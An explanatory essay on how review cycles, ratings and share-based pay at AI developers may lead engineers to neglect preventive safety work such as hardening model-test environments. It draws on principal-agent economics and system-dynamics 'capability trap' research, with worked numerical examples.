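# How AI developers' performance reviews and pay affect engineers' preventive safety work

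## What preventive safety work is and how AI developers reward engineers

Preventive safety work makes a later failure less likely or less harmful. At a company that develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, it includes building monitoring that would catch a misbehaving model and hardening the closed environments in which engineers test new models. Much of this work has a deferred payoff, meaning that its benefit appears only after the period covered by a manager's evaluation, or only as a failure that does not happen. Engineers usually receive ratings and raises once or twice a year. This mismatch may lead them to do less prevention than their employer would want, and changing how they are reviewed and paid may or may not fix that. Economists have studied the general problem for decades, and safety researchers have studied it in power plants and factories. Hardly anyone has studied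 it inside a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models.

Suppose an engineer at such a company has a quarter to spend on one of two projects. The first is a feature that lets business customers connect the company's model to their calendars. It would ship in about week ten, and by the end of the quarter the engineer would have a graph of people using it. The second is to harden the environment in which the company tests models before release by closing unneeded network routes, replacing shared passwords, and adding an alarm that sounds if a model under test reaches a machine it should not. If the second project succeeds, a graph of breaches would show zero, just as it did the quarter before.

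Building a feature is sometimes a better choice than hardening. Some hardening guards against failures that would never have happened, and a company needs to ship features to keep developing models. But even when the engineer, her manager and the company all agree that hardening is worth more this quarter, she may still expect a better review or more pay for building the feature.

### Delay, attribution and measurement

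People often explain her difficulty by saying that prevention is invisible. That runs together three obstacles that call for different remedies.

Delay means that the benefit comes after the review. For plenty of ordinary work, this is the only problem. If an engineer rewrites a billing system in the autumn so that it costs less to run from the following summer, the savings are easy to measure and to credit to her, but they come after her review. An employer can deal with this by paying part of the reward later or by considering old work in next year's review.

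Attribution is the difficulty of telling whose work prevented a failure. If four teams work on a service and its outages fall from twenty a quarter to eight, the drop is quick and easy to count, but it is still unclear whose work caused it. Waiting another year does not help. Rewarding the four teams together might, though each member's reward then depends less on her own effort.

Counting incidents is a poor way to measure preventive work when the incidents are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test environment has a 4% chance of a serious breach in any year, and that good hardening cuts this to 2%. The chance of a year without a breach is then 96% without effective hardening and 98% with it, so a year without a breach multiplies the odds that the hardening worked by 98/96, or about 1.02. A manager who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the hardening worked should raise that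 estimate to only 50.5%. A breach would change the estimate more, lowering it to 33%, but it could count against good work, since even a well-hardened environment suffers a breach one year in fifty. To tell the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the company would have to watch roughly 1,100 environments of each kind for a year.

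The year 2000 date bug shows that the value of preventive work can be hard to judge even when the results come without much delay. Programmers spent years repairing software before a known date, and few important systems failed when it arrived. People still argue about how much of the work was necessary, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs.

The engineer's hardening project faces all three obstacles. Paying her a bonus three years later would deal with the delay, but whoever decided on the bonus would learn very little from three years without an incident. Features have some of these problems too (a sales team may deserve the credit for the usage graph), but her hardening project has them to a much greater degree.

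### Reviews, ratings and "impact"

AI developers publish little about how they judge engineers, so this outline has to draw on other technology companies, some of which put their staff handbooks online.

The programmer Kent Beck, in an essay on the incentives that performance reviews create, describes how they usually work. Once or twice a year, managers draft an evaluation of each employee. They then compare their drafts with other managers' and adjust them until everyone has a grade, a step that many companies call calibration. Good grades bring rewards, and poor ones bring counselling or dismissal. Beck complains that this process gives people a reason to seek good evaluations, which is not always the same as doing good work.

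GitLab's *Talent Assessment* handbook page shows how soon a review can follow the work it covers. GitLab is a software company, not a frontier AI developer. For the 2026 cycle, employees assessed themselves between 12 and 23 January. Managers entered ratings and promotion nominations in the last week of January, leaders held calibration sessions through February, and the annual pay review followed in March. An engineer who finished hardening a test environment at the end of December would have about three weeks to see whether the work made a difference before her self-assessment was due.

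Calibration, where managers meet to compare their engineers' ratings, probably makes things harder for an engineer whose preventive work dealt with dangerous old network routes. Her own manager may understand exactly why the routes were dangerous, but the other managers are arguing for their own engineers, and they can explain a feature with a usage graph in one sentence.

Managers commonly look for "impact", which roughly means the difference someone's work made to something the company cares about. Fortune (2023) reported that under the system Google introduced in May 2022, employees receive one rating a year, on a scale from "not enough" impact to "outstanding" or "transformative" impact, and promotions happen twice a year. Google may have changed the details since. Sourcegraph, which makes tools for programmers, describes an "impact review" in its *Manager Guide*, in which managers decide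 ratings, pay and promotions together.

Preventing a breach counts as "impact" by any sensible reading of the word, but it is hard to demonstrate because the engineer cannot point to a breach that didn't happen. She can list the routes she closed, or show that an attack that used to succeed against the environment now fails. Measurements like these, made before any harm occurs, are leading indicators. A manager who accepts them can assess the work without waiting for a rare and delayed event. Whether managers at AI developers accept them is not public.

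The best description of promotion at OpenAI comes from the jobs site Built In, which reports that the company has no fixed annual cycle and promotes people once they are working at the next level. This is weak evidence because it is an outsider's summary. If it is right, the calendar matters less at OpenAI than at GitLab, and a manager's impression of someone's recent work matters more. That would not obviously help an engineer who does hardening work.

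Engineers also respond to what leadership asks for. In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's north star and that they should weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the memo, including Brockman's advice to plan around six months instead of two years. Brockman left room for some long-term bets, such as drug development. The memo sets out priorities, not rules for rating staff, but an engineer could easily apply it when choosing between the calendar feature and the test environment.

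Anthropic's documents for its stock-market listing point in a similar direction, though less directly. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists some of the productivity figures that the company gave investors: in the third quarter of 2026 its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and revenue per employee over twelve months reached $6.6 million. These figures cover the whole company, and Anthropic may well judge individuals by quite different ones. But they do show which kinds of work are easy to measure, and a preventive fix such as closing a network route might add only a dozen lines to a count of code.

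### Shares, vesting and early sales

AI developers pay engineers in shares as well as salary and bonus, and the amounts are unusually large. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, based on figures the company gave investors. The Wall Street Journal found that this average was 34 times as high as at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. OpenAI expected share-based pay to reach 46% of its revenue that year, compared with a norm of about 6%.

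Companies normally grant shares when an employee joins or after a good review, then transfer ownership in instalments, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves early loses the shares that haven't vested. Many companies also impose a waiting period, or "cliff", before the first instalment. OpenAI used to make new staff wait six months but ended that rule in 2025. That summer, Meta hired more than 20 people away from OpenAI, and OpenAI responded in August with one-time bonuses for some of its research and engineering staff, some worth millions. These retention bonuses reward people for staying, regardless of which projects they chose.

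At Anthropic, most share units vest over four years of service. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, which summarises the listing documents, reports that the units also carry a "performance-based" condition. This condition was that the company's registration for its stock-market listing take effect, which happened on 18 November 2026. It does not concern employees' performance at work. Once Anthropic has granted the units, they vest at the same rate for an engineer who ships features and one who hardens the test environment, as long as both keep their jobs, though ratings can affect the size of the next grant.

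Staff at a private company cannot sell their shares on an exchange, so OpenAI and Anthropic arranged sales for them. OpenAI's sale in October 2025 totaled $6.6 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees took part, and about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. In 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more with its own money, according to Walter (2026) in *OpenAI-Aktie*. Anthropic's sale in April 2026 was worth about $4.66 billion, at $25.91 a share.

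Seven months later Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83. The price of any shares an engineer kept from April to November more than tripled, whatever performance rating she received. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, puts employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Individual stakes vary widely, and Anthropic does not disclose them. Using a model, the share marketplace Hill estimates that some 600 employees hold more than $100 million and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that joining early had mattered more than being senior.

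Sums like these make it less clear that engineers follow the rating because it sets their pay. That depends on incentive strength, which is how much an engineer's pay or rating changes when a measured result changes. For someone with $20 million in shares, one step up the rating scale may change her wealth very little. She may care more about the promotion itself, or about the projects and computing power it brings, which still depend on the review. A recent hire with a small share grant has a stronger financial reason to follow the rating. Large shareholdings also give staff a stake in the company avoiding a disaster. How far share awards favour safety in practice is a separate question, on which there is evidence from banking and other industries.

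### How long staff stay

Delay hurts more if the engineer expects to leave before the benefit arrives. No AI developer appears to publish figures on how long its engineers stay, but Anthropic's headcount gives a minimum for the share of its staff who are recent hires. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Even if none of the 940 had left, about 82% of the staff would have joined within the previous 21 months. Headcount rose by about 170% in the last twelve of those months, so at least six in ten had been there for less than a year.

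This measures how recently people joined, not how soon they leave. A company whose headcount nearly triples in a year has a short average tenure even if nobody resigns. Few people seem to resign from Anthropic. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Benson described very little attrition and said that staff understood what they would give up by leaving. That is one outsider's impression from the time of the listing.

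Anthropic's listing may change how much unvested shares encourage engineers to stay. The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* puts employees' paper gains on options at $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had already vested. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. The earliest employees therefore have less reason to stay for unvested shares, while most of the newer ones still have years of vesting ahead. An engineer who joined in 2026 has a good financial reason to still be at the company when a breach she could have prevented happens. Her manager may have moved to another team by then, and in a company growing this fast, the person reviewing her may never have seen the old test environment.

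### Safety specialists and other engineers

Some people at AI developers do safety work full time. OpenAI has advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post concerned with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus shares, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Like everyone else, a specialist like this has trouble showing that her work prevented a rare event. But the company hired her to do prevention work, so she can show a reviewer the tests she built or the risks she assessed without first explaining why she was not shipping a feature.

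It is hard to say how many such specialists there are relative to everyone else. Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft listing document, and described the returns on that research as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. The closest measure is Anthropic's statement that safety used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. But computing power is a poor guide to the number of specialists, because some preventive work, such as hardening a network, uses almost no computing power.

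Most engineers build products, run the computing clusters or train models. Safety is one of their several duties, and spending a week on it means taking that week from another project. The engineer with the free quarter belongs to this group. A safety specialist would not have had to choose between the test environment and a calendar feature.

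## Economic models of effort that is hard to measure and slow to pay off

Economists would treat the choice between the calendar feature and the test environment as a principal–agent problem. A principal (here the employer) hires an agent (the engineer) but cannot see exactly how she spends her time, so her pay has to depend on an imperfect measure of her work. In the early models the agent had a single task, and the main question was how much of her pay should depend on that measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave her several tasks, so pay also affects how she divides her attention among them. This creates the multitasking problem: rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the part that is hard to measure. Their example was teaching, where critics of pay based on test scores feared that teachers would drill basic skills and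 neglect curiosity and writing.

### Paying for one task out of two

Let a be the engineer's extra effort on shipping features and b her extra effort on prevention. "Extra" means beyond what she would do for a flat salary, so a and b can be negative. A unit of shipping is worth B1 to the employer and a unit of prevention is worth B2. The employer's measure of shipping, such as a usage count, is the sum of a and random noise with variance s². The employer has no measure of prevention. It pays a salary plus α for each unit of measured shipping, so α is the incentive strength.

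The engineer dislikes effort as much as losing ½(a² + b²) + g·a·b in money. When g is positive, the tasks compete, because the more she ships, the more she dislikes each further hour of prevention. She is also risk-averse, so she dislikes the uncertainty of a bonus based on a noisy measure as much as losing ½·r·s²·α² in money, where r is her degree of risk aversion.

She picks a and b to make α·a minus her effort cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either task would gain her nothing:

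α = a + g·b

0 = b + g·a

The second line gives b = −g·a, so each extra unit of shipping reduces prevention by g units. Solving both lines gives a = α/(1 − g²) and b = −g·α/(1 − g²).

The employer can work this out in advance. It also has to cover her effort and risk through her salary, or she will work elsewhere, so it does best by maximising the value of both tasks minus those two costs:

α·(B1 − g·B2)/(1 − g²) − ½·α²/(1 − g²) − ½·r·s²·α²

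The best incentive is therefore

α = (B1 − g·B2) / (1 + r·s²·(1 − g²))

The older reason for keeping bonuses small is risk and noise, which are in the denominator. The new term, g·B2 in the numerator, means that the more valuable prevention is, the less the employer should pay for shipping, even if it measures shipping perfectly.

In an invented example with B1 = 1, g = 0.5 and r·s² = 1/3, the best incentive is 0.2 if prevention is worth 1.5 (B2 = 1.5), but would be 0.8 if prevention had no value (B2 = 0). The table shows what different incentives would do when B2 = 1.5.

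| Pay per unit of measured shipping | Extra shipping | Change in prevention | Total gain compared with a flat salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | −0.13 | +0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | −0.53 | −0.27 |

An employer that ignored prevention and set the bonus at 0.8 would lose eight times as much as the best bonus could gain. Any bonus above 0.4 is worse than none. If prevention were worth more than 2, the formula would give a negative incentive, meaning a penalty for shipping. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker who can hide or destroy output at no cost would avoid the penalty, so in practice the best incentive would be zero.

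Measuring prevention would help far more than adjusting the shipping bonus. If the employer had a measure of prevention as noisy as its measure of shipping, it should pay about 0.62 for shipping and 1.05 for prevention, and the total gain would be 0.80 instead of 0.03. So even a rough leading indicator, such as the share of known attacks that a test environment blocks, might help a lot, provided it tracks the prevention that matters. If an engineer can raise it by blocking easy attacks and ignoring hard ones, the employer has the multitasking problem again within prevention.

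The result also depends on g being positive. An engineer who has just built a service knows where it is weak, so she may find it easier to secure than anyone else would. In that case g is negative, and paying for shipping increases prevention. A negative g seems plausible for tests written alongside the code, but less so for a separate hardening project that competes for time in the same quarter.

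### What people do without a bonus

A flat salary works in this model only because people do some work without a reward for each piece of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit, and that below that limit she will divide her time as her employer asks.

In their most extreme case, an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other, and the job is worthless if the worker neglects the unmeasured task entirely. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured one, so the employer should pay a flat wage even to someone who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and frustrating: a builder in a hurry would take less care. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that renovation plans change so often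 that a deadline clause would keep lapsing.

Much therefore depends on how much prevention engineers would do anyway. Some joined an AI developer because they worry about AI accidents, and others think that leaving a test environment insecure is bad engineering. In theory, if an engineer's aims match her employer's exactly, a flat salary produces the ideal result. If they match less closely, professional ethics or belief in the mission still raises the level of prevention she starts from, but does not by itself stop a shipping bonus from reducing it. In the example, each 0.1 added to the bonus reduces prevention by about 0.07, whether she started high or low.

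That last step is open to doubt. A professional duty may work as a fixed limit, so that an engineer who won't sign off an unsafe system for a small bonus won't do it for a large one either. A smooth cost formula can't represent such a limit. Bonuses might also weaken the motive itself, a possibility that experimenters have tested. Belief in a mission can favour either task. Someone who thinks her company must stay ahead for AI to turn out well may see shipping the feature as the safety work.

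### Separate jobs and rules

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider dividing the work between two people. In their model, the employer should never make both responsible for the same task. One person should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and strong incentives, and the other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and weak incentives. This is an argument for employing safety specialists. With the numbers above, an engineer who only shipped could have an incentive of 0.75 without neglecting prevention, because prevention would be the specialists' job.

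They acknowledge that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", because it lets an employer split work however it likes. Separate jobs are little help when prevention is part of ordinary work. A specialist can build an alarm for the test environment, but the engineer writing the calendar feature still has to be careful herself.

An employer that cannot reward a task can still restrict the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to personal business during working hours and conclude that rules should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. On this view, some bureaucracy is a sensible response to bad measurement. The same logic would justify a release gate, a review that a product or model must pass before it moves to the next stage. An engineer then gains less by skipping preventive work, because she cannot ship without it.

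The evidence for these models comes from other kinds of work. Electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. Both patterns fit the theory, but they only show which contracts companies choose. They don't show what happens to the neglected task when a bonus changes.

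### Rewards that arrive late

Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Preventive work often takes longer than that to show results, and a delayed reward is worth less to an engineer because she would rather have the money now and may have left by the time it is due.

Suppose an engineer discounts the future at 10% a year and leaves at a rate of 0.5 a year, for an average stay of two years. A reward due in three years, which she loses if she leaves, is worth e^(−(0.1 + 0.5) × 3) of its face value to her, or about 17%. If she can keep it after leaving, it is worth e^(−0.1 × 3), or about 74%. So most of the loss in value comes from the chance of leaving. With a departure rate of 0.1 a year, the reward she loses by leaving would be worth about 55%. One observer described low attrition at Anthropic, which suggests that its engineers may be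 closer to this case, at least for now.

To match one dollar today, the employer would have to promise about $6 if engineers who leave forfeit the reward, or $1.35 if they keep it. The expected cost is $1.35 either way, because only 22% of engineers would stay to collect the $6. But an engineer who dislikes risk will prefer the reward she can keep, and one who already plans to leave next year will ignore a reward she would forfeit. The calculation also treats leaving as a matter of luck, but a large deferred reward gives people a reason to stay. That may be why companies like it, whatever its effect on prevention.

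### Incidents too rare to grade anyone

Waiting helps only if the employer learns something in the meantime. If careless teams had serious incidents at a rate of 2% a year and careful teams at 1%, the company would need about 2,350 team-years of records in each group to tell the rates apart by the usual statistical standards. With 50 careful teams and 50 careless ones, that would take 47 years, and it would show only that the groups differ, so the company still could not use incident counts to grade a single team.

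Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are more promising because there are more of them. If they were twenty times as common as incidents and careless teams had twice as many, the company would need about 118 team-years in each group, which the same hundred teams would supply in under two and a half years. But people have to report near misses, and a team that expects a bad rating for them can report fewer.

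Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out how long an employer should wait before paying. Later pay can draw on more information about what the worker did, but it costs more because she is less patient than her employer. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2019 working paper includes a case close to preventive work, in which the employer learns mainly from failures that don't happen. Let S(t) be the chance of getting to time t without a failure. The value of the information is then

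I(t) = 1 − S(t | careless) / S(t | careful)

I(t) measures how strongly a clean record up to time t indicates that the worker took care. It starts at zero and rises towards one. In the simplest version, the employer should pay when the percentage growth rate of I has fallen to the difference between the worker's discount rate and the employer's.

At the incident rates above, a careful engineer has a 97% chance of no incident after three years and a careless one 94%, which puts I at only about 0.03. A bonus makes care worthwhile only if its value to her today, multiplied by I, covers what care costs her. If care costs her $10,000, perhaps through a smaller raise, a three-year bonus for a clean record would have to be worth about $340,000 to her, and she would very probably collect it even if she were careless. If her discount rate is ten percentage points higher than her employer's, the best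 payment date is about nine and a half years away, and the bonus still has to be worth $110,000. If the failure rates were 40% a year for careless engineers and 20% for careful ones, a three-year bonus of about $22,000 would be enough. Deferred pay looks much better suited to slow but fairly common failures than to rare disasters.

Hoffmann and colleagues find that an employer should pay sooner when a worker has good offers elsewhere, because it must give her a large package anyway and can make part of it conditional. They also cite evidence that executives' pay is spread over longer periods at companies that do more research and development, which fits their theory if information arrives slowly there. But executives are easier to hold responsible for results than engineers are. The model also has only one worker, who makes one choice, and an employer that keeps its promises. In a team of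 eight, the employer could learn even less about any one member from a clean record. Bank regulators have nevertheless required deferral for senior bankers, whose bad loans may take years to show.

### Reputation and looking good now

Even on a flat salary, the engineer would still have reasons to prefer the feature, because people are also forming an opinion of her. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, studied these "career concerns". Nobody in the model knows how able the worker is. Employers judge her ability from her results and set future wages accordingly, so she has a reason to improve today's results by means they can't see, even without a bonus. Holmstrom found that this can help or harm the employer, depending on how closely what builds her reputation matches what makes the company money. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected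 some of the mathematics without changing the qualitative results.

This weakens the case for flat pay as a remedy. It also suggests that career concerns affect new staff most, because each result does more to change opinions of someone little known. Most of Anthropic's staff are recent hires. But career concerns can also encourage preventive work. Hardening a test environment is a good career move if engineers at other companies hear about the work and admire it, though much security work stays confidential.

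Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied similar reasoning to company managers and the stock market. A manager can raise this year's earnings in ways that investors can't see and that reduce next year's earnings by more, for instance by cutting customer service. Investors use current earnings to predict future ones, but they aren't fooled, because they know managers do this and subtract the usual boost. If one manager stopped, investors would still subtract it, and her company would look worse than it was, so all managers keep doing it.

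The size of the damage comes from one equation. Let c′ be the amount of next year's earnings that a manager gives up to gain the last dollar of this year's. Let i be the discount rate, π the share of her stock that she will sell soon, and w the weight that investors put on current earnings. Then

c′ = (1 + i)/(1 − π) × (1 + π·w/i)

With i at 10%, π at 10% and w at 0.5, the manager will give up as much as $1.83 next year for a dollar now, while a manager who cared only about the long run would give up at most $1.10. A modest interest in the current share price does a lot of harm here because investors project one good year into all later years.

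Something similar could happen in an engineering team. Engineers skip a few tests to finish sooner, their manager assumes everyone does, and the engineer who writes all her tests looks slow. This only happens when the manager can't see the omissions. Stein notes that investors can easily identify spending on a new factory, so managers are unlikely to sacrifice it. A hardening project with a name and a place on the team's plan is a bit like the factory, so skipped tests inside the calendar feature are the greater worry.

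The economist Michael Jensen disagreed, arguing that investors recognise inflated earnings, so managers who care about share prices have no reason to inflate them. He also argued that market pressure usefully stops managers from spending money on projects they happen to like, and cited evidence that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment. Stein replies that prices would also rise if short-sighted managers approved only the very best projects. This reply is sound, but it shows how hard the theory is to refute, and Stein accepts that ordinary accounting data cannot rule out much of the short-sighted behaviour it describes. Jensen's point about discipline also applies to engineers, since some hardening projects are pursued mainly out of personal interest, and managers are right to ask what they are for.

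### Bonuses that rest on trust

A manager who understands the test environment could judge the hardening directly and recommend a bonus for it. But no court can enforce a bonus that depends on her opinion, so the engineer has to trust the company to pay.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, examined when an engineer can reasonably trust a company to pay a bonus based on its own judgment of the work. If the company breaks its promise, it saves the bonus once but loses the engineer's cooperation afterwards. In the basic model, the company will pay only if the profit it expects from each further period of cooperation is at least the bonus multiplied by its discount rate. In an example from their 1993 working paper version, the ideal bonus is 1. A company with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise all of it, but at 7% it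 can promise only about 0.89, and at 10% nothing.

A chance that the relationship will end has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Under the working paper's formula, a 5% discount rate with a 5% chance of ending in each period is equivalent to a discount rate of about 10.5%, which is high enough to eliminate the bonus in the example. The relationship can continue after one engineer leaves if her successors know whether the company kept its word. But if the promise really depends on her manager, and managers change teams every year, she has good reason to doubt it.

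Better objective measures can make trust-based bonuses harder to sustain. If a company can run well enough on pay tied to those measures alone, it loses less by breaking a promise to pay a bonus, so staff have less reason to believe the promise. Baker and colleagues show that good enough measures can rule out every trust-based bonus, even one that would otherwise have worked perfectly. The effect reverses when the measures are too poor to support a profitable arrangement on their own. Improving them then makes the relationship more valuable, so the company can credibly promise a larger bonus. It is hard to tell which case applies to an AI developer that has started measuring how much code its engineers write.

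The working paper includes cases of both the danger and a possible remedy. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, pays workers for each piece they produce, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay has come from a bonus based on managers' views of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

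None of this works unless managers judge well. Baker and colleagues allow for imperfect assessments in part of their analysis, but leave biased supervisors for later work. Calibration meetings add a further difficulty, because an engineer's own manager may intend to keep a promise about the test environment, but the other managers in the meeting never made that promise.

### Tolerating early failure

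Some preventive work is closer to research, such as developing a new method for detecting a misbehaving model. Nobody may know whether the method will work, and the first attempt will probably fail. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, considers a worker who can use a familiar method or try a new one in each of two periods. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 70%. The new method is then worth trying first even if its initial chance is only 42%, because the worker can keep using it if it works and switch back if it doesn't.

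An ordinary bonus for success in the first period would discourage workers from trying a new method, since the familiar one is more likely to earn it. In Manso's model, the best scheme pays nothing for an early success alone. It pays for success in both periods and for success after a failure, and sometimes even for the early failure. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

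The employer has to commit to the whole scheme in advance. When the aim is to get people to try new methods, a series of short contracts always costs more than one long contract, and sometimes it can't achieve the aim at all. Annual reviews without a longer-term commitment closely resemble short contracts. Threatening to fire people who fail has mixed effects, because it deters idleness but also drives them back to the familiar method. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* reports laboratory evidence that supports combining tolerance of early failure with rewards for later success.

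Engineers already know how to do much preventive work, such as replacing a shared password, and tolerating failure at it would be a mistake. Even for new detection methods, Manso's scheme requires someone to notice when the work eventually succeeds, and Manso finds that timely feedback is essential. Engineers can get that feedback by planting faults or staging attacks to see whether the detector catches them. If they wait for a real incident instead, the employer may be unable to tell whether an engineer spent the year on an experiment that failed or did little work.

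## Simulation models of how organisations come to neglect prevention

In the economic models, an engineer neglects prevention because her pay or reputation makes that the better choice. Researchers in system dynamics, which simulates how quantities build up and run down over time, describe how a team can drift into neglect even when its managers and engineers would all prefer to do more prevention. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this the capability trap. Pressure for output leads a team to cut prevention, which causes more failures, and fixing those leaves even less time for prevention. Their account draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors.

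They write about "improvement", which includes preventive maintenance, training, documentation and tracing the causes of defects. Preventive safety work is only part of improvement, and their theory fits some kinds of safety work better than others.

### How the trap works

In the model, a team's output depends on the hours people spend producing and on the team's capability, which is how much they produce per hour. Capability builds up slowly when people invest in it. It declines when they don't, because machines wear, staff leave and procedures go out of date.

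When output falls short of a target, a manager can press people to work longer or faster. Repenning and Sterman call this the Work Harder loop. It closes the gap quickly, but only for as long as people keep up the extra effort.

In the Work Smarter loop, the manager instead has people remove the causes of the shortfall. Fixing one cause makes every later hour of work more productive. But this takes months for a simple process, such as a machine in a workshop, can take several years for product development, and may fail.

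Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they can meet a rising target only by taking time from improvement. This is the Shortcuts loop. Output rises at once, and skipped maintenance does little harm for a while. A software engineer who skips documentation to finish on time loses time weeks or months later, when she has to fix bugs in code she no longer remembers well.

The Reinvestment loop can run in either direction. When a team's capability is rising, it meets its targets with time to spare, which it can put into more improvement. When its capability is falling, it misses its targets by more and takes even more time from improvement. Landry and Sterman point out in their 2017 paper *The Capability Trap* that the downward direction is more likely. Working harder necessarily takes time from improvement, but the time that improvement saves is reinvested only if managers resist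 cutting staff or raising targets.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Eight engineers, with about 100 engineer-weeks a quarter, build features and maintain the systems those features run on. Each weakness in those systems requires one engineer-week of repairs every quarter. The engineers start with 30 weaknesses, ten new ones appear each quarter, and removing one takes two engineer-weeks of prevention. If they spend 20 engineer-weeks a quarter on prevention, they can hold the number of weaknesses at 30 indefinitely and have 50 engineer-weeks left each quarter for building features.

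Now their manager raises the shipping target to 58 weeks. The engineers can't postpone repairs, so they take the time from prevention. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if they raised prevention to 30 weeks a quarter instead. "Lead" is total shipping so far compared with a team that changed nothing.

| Quarter | Repair | Prevention | Shipping | Lead | Shipping with more prevention | Lead with more prevention |
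|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 58 | +8 | 40 | −10 |
| 2 | 34 | 8 | 58 | +16 | 45 | −15 |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 58 | +24 | 50 | −15 |
| 4 | 49 | 0 | 51 | +25 | 55 | −10 |
| 5 | 59 | 0 | 41 | +16 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 69 | 0 | 31 | −3 | 65 | +15 |

After a year, the team that cut prevention has shipped 12.5% more than it otherwise would have, and the team that increased prevention has shipped 5% less. An annual review based on shipping would wrongly favour the first team. If that team's manager left at that point, she would leave with a good record, and her successor would have to explain the second year's results.

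Repenning and Sterman find the same two patterns in their simulations and call them "better before worse" and "worse before better". In the second, results get worse at first because prevention takes time, then improve because there are fewer repairs to do.

To get out of the trap, a team has to ship much less work at first. If the first team spends 30 weeks a quarter on prevention from the fifth quarter, it ships 11 weeks' worth of work that quarter instead of 41, and 16 instead of 31 in the next. It needs six quarters to get back to about 30 weaknesses. If it waits until the seventh quarter, when it has 79 weaknesses, repairs leave it with only 21 weeks, and it has to spend 20 of those on prevention just to stop the number of weaknesses from rising. Realistically, it would then need extra staff or permission to shut some systems down.

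The example assumes that every weakness creates a steady need for repairs. That is reasonable for unreliable tests or a service that keeps going down, but a forgotten network route in a test environment causes no repairs until something gets through it. A team that stopped closing such routes could keep the time it saved for years, with no increase in repairs to warn it. Landry and Sterman describe the same problem in infrastructure, where defects can make a system less safe without causing a breakdown that would alert anyone. Neglect that can lead to rare disasters may therefore persist without a vicious cycle, so the trap explains everyday failures better.

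### Why managers blame their staff

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers often learn the wrong lesson from what is happening. People tend to look for causes close to a problem in time and place, and to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. A manager can easily blame a machine operator standing beside a pile of defective parts, but a poor maintenance procedure that caused the defects is much harder to spot.

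Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours per person each week and pressures the staff to provide them. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When capability declines months later, the staff seem to be slacking again, so the manager adds more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the self-confirming attribution error.

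Staff make the error worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would be discovered first. Managers who discover this trust their staff less and monitor them more closely, which takes more time. Eventually the managers are right that staff are evading the rules, but the targets left staff little choice.

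The trap also affects promotions. A company that depends on last-minute rescues promotes the people who carry them out, and they favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen this way. At such a company, an engineer who hardens a test environment may lose a promotion to a colleague who spent a weekend containing a breach that hardening would have prevented.

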